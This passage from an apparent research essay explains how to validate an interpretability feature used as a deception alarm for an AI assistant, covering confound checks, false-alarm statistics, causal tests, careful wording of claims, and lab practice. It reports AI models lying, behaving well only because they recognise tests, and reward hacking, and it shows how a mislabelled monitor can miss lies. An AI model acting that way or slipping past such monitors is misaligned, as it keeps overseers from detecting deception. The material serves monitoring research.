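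The researcher next trains a classifier on the text alone, using the same examples and as much of each conversation as the assistant saw. If this classifier does as well as the feature, as word counts did against the harmfulness probes, the researcher can rewrite the examples until the classifier is near chance, then test the feature again. If the feature's score has also fallen to chance, a label such as "phrases typical of excuses" may fit better. A still harder test uses cases where the same denial is a lie from one model and true from another, as in the tests of models with hidden goals. A company may also not need the feature if a text classifier can catch the same lies.

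Lies and honest responses should each come from several sources, and the researcher should keep some sources of each out of all the earlier steps. The researcher must also keep the alarm threshold they set with the earlier data. A feature that detects deception in emails but not in AI agents' logs might keep the label "deception in emails".

The new sources also need enough honest responses to bound the false-alarm rate. A monitor with a 3% false-alarm rate has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 100 honest responses, because $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.05. A test of that size with no false alarms therefore rules out a rate of 3% with about 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 honest responses without a false alarm, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

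Someone should also check the labels of the test texts. DeceptionBench, a collection of scenarios for testing whether models deceive, reports 97.1% agreement with human judges. Gupta and colleagues audited it and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive.

The last step is the causal test, in which the researcher gives the assistant an incentive to lie, sets the feature to zero and counts the lies. If lies become rarer but the assistant also stops playing fictional characters, the feature may affect role-play in general. If the assistant stops following harmless instructions as well, "following instructions" may describe the effect better. If only the lies become rarer, and setting matched features to zero has no such effect, the researcher has evidence that the feature affects lying on these prompts.

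If the intervention doesn't change the responses, the researcher can conclude only that the model's use of the feature is "not established". Eftekharizadeh rules out strengthening the intervention until the responses change, because that would be another search for a favorable result. The feature may still be good enough for an alarm, since, as Gupta and colleagues note, the best direction for predicting a behavior can differ from the best direction for changing it.

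### Wording the claim

Joshi and colleagues use a three-step ladder from the study of causation. The first step covers associations, the second covers the effects of interventions, and the third covers what would have happened in a particular case. The table adapts their example about refusal to the deception feature:

| Evidence | Wording it permits | Wording it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| The feature separates lies from matched honest responses in new sources | "The feature predicts lies in these sources" | "The model represents deception here" |
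| Removing the feature reduces lying more than removing matched features does | "Removing the feature reduces lying on these prompts" | "This is the model's deception mechanism" |
| A model of the computation shows what would have happened in one case | "Without the feature, this response would have been honest" | "The same is true of other responses" |

They also compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They placed verbs such as "predicts" on the first step, "affects" and "mediates" on the second, and "encodes", "represents" and "computes" on the third. By this standard, 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than their methods support. The share fell to 47% when they excused conventional phrases, such as "the circuit" for a circuit that may not be the only one.

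Language models did most of the coding, and they agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Many researchers also write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can read something. Joshi and colleagues therefore say the figures measure how easily readers could misunderstand the claims and do not show that the findings are unreliable.

### Where the proposals disagree

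A causal claim should be specific, but the proposals test specificity in different ways. Gupta and colleagues ask whether an intervention changes the target behavior more than it changes related behaviors. Eftekharizadeh asks whether it changes the target behavior more than a matched intervention does. An experiment can pass one test and fail the other. For example, removing the deception feature might reduce lying without affecting arithmetic, but removing many other features might do the same. The test plan above therefore needs both comparisons.

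Gupta and colleagues also disagree with Joshi and colleagues about what counts as the strongest evidence. Gupta and colleagues describe three levels of evidence: what a model does, what harm or other effect this causes, and why the model does it. Their example of the third level is a 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who removed a direction from several models' activations. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their general abilities stayed about the same. On Joshi and colleagues' ladder, this kind of experiment reaches only the second step, because it shows that the direction affects refusal, but other parts of the model might be able to produce refusals too. "Level 3 evidence" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher says whose levels they are using.

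A more basic dispute is whether a monitor needs a correct label at all. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team now tries to solve practical problems directly and judges its methods by how well they work. Joshi and colleagues reply that a method's success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail at the real goal. A team could accept both arguments by relying on a monitor only in the conditions where they have tested it.

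The full plan takes a lot of work. Crossing four yes-or-no properties (whether a text is honest, is fictional, follows a deceptive instruction and mentions lying) gives 16 combinations. At 300 texts each, that is 4,800 texts per source, and some combinations may be hard to find or write. Interventions require more experiments and people to judge the results, and each failed label uses up its test data. A company could do this for the few features it plans to rely on, but no one could do it for the millions in a large SAE.

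Waiting for strong evidence can also be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that opponents of regulation have used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They argue that weak evidence can justify precautions, including monitoring, as long as no one describes it as strong. By this reasoning, the company could turn on its alarm before finishing the tests but should not call it a validated deception detector.

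### Alarms when deception is rare

Suppose the feature passes, and that it detects 90% of deceptive responses and raises false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses would give these results:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

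$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

This is a good detector by most standards. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, its AUROC is about 0.995. On a test set where half the responses are deceptive, 99% of its alarms would be right. In deployment, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one honest response in 1,100, for half of its alarms to be right.

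Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the company automatically blocked every flagged response, it would block 11 honest responses for each deceptive one. But if people review the alarms, they can find 90 of the 100 deceptive responses by reading 1,089 responses instead of 100,000.

A second automatic check could reduce the work further. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 81 true and about 50 false alarms remain, so about 62% are true. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both checks react to the same confound and the second confirms half of the false alarms, only 14% of the remaining alarms are true.

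The number of alarms is also a poor measure of how often the assistant deceives people. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1.09% instead of 1% would raise about as many alarms even if the assistant never deceived anyone.

### A useful monitor with the wrong label

Suppose the feature responds to disobeying an instruction, and the earlier tests missed this. In the company's data, the assistant disobeys an instruction in 90% of its deceptive responses and 1% of its honest ones. A perfect detector of disobedience would produce exactly the results in the table without detecting deception. The monitor would be useful, and the people reviewing its alarms might never notice that the label is wrong.

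However, the detection rate is now just the share of deceptive responses that disobey an instruction, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest responses that disobey one. Both rates can change even if the feature stays the same.

For example, new customers might give the assistant contradictory instructions, so that 10% of its honest responses disobey one of them. The monitor would then raise 9,990 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The company would at least notice the jump in alarms.

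It would be more dangerous if customers started telling the assistant to hide faults in their products. Most of its deceptive responses would then follow an instruction. If only 20% of them still disobeyed an instruction, the monitor would catch 20 of the 100 instead of 90, but total alarms would fall only from 1,089 to 1,019. Reading random responses without alarms would reveal the problem slowly, because only about one in 1,200 would be deceptive. It would be more efficient to regularly run known lies of several kinds through the monitor, including lies that follow instructions.

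A correct label makes such failures less likely but doesn't prevent all of them, because the scores can still shift on new texts, as they did for the harmfulness probes.

### How laboratories use these tools

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on research that could help safety work within about 18 months. Its main goal used to be a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team also helps investigate incidents in which models behaved badly,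 where a central question is often what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translation tool. It consists of two copies of a language model trained together. The first describes a set of activations in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

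The descriptions are concept labels for individual activations, and they can be confounded too. Training rewards any description that helps rebuild the activations, and "dialogue in a spy novel" might help just as much as "the character is lying". Fraser-Taliante and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods.

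Laboratories use labeled directions to change models as well as to monitor them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, this was because the model recognized the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction labeled "evaluation awareness" from the activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. This shows that the original result was fragile, whatever the direction represents. But interpreting the 8% as misbehavior the model had been hiding requires the label to be accurate. If the direction also represents caution, subtracting it could cause misbehavior that would not occur in ordinary use. Subtracting other directions whose removal makes the model less cautious, but no less aware of tests, would help distinguish these explanations.

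The company Goodfire has built probes to detect reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend, such as by cheating on a test. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) says that the probes can do so in real time and at scale. Its summary describes a "clear internal signal" that accompanies reward hacking, which claims only an association. The title's claim that models "know" is stronger, and would need evidence that the signal tracks the cheating and not just the kinds of task where cheating is common.

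Joshi and colleagues single out a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues, on probes for monitoring a production system, as an example of careful wording. Kramár and colleagues report a successful deployment and say that probes "may be promising", but they also report cases in which probes fail to generalize.
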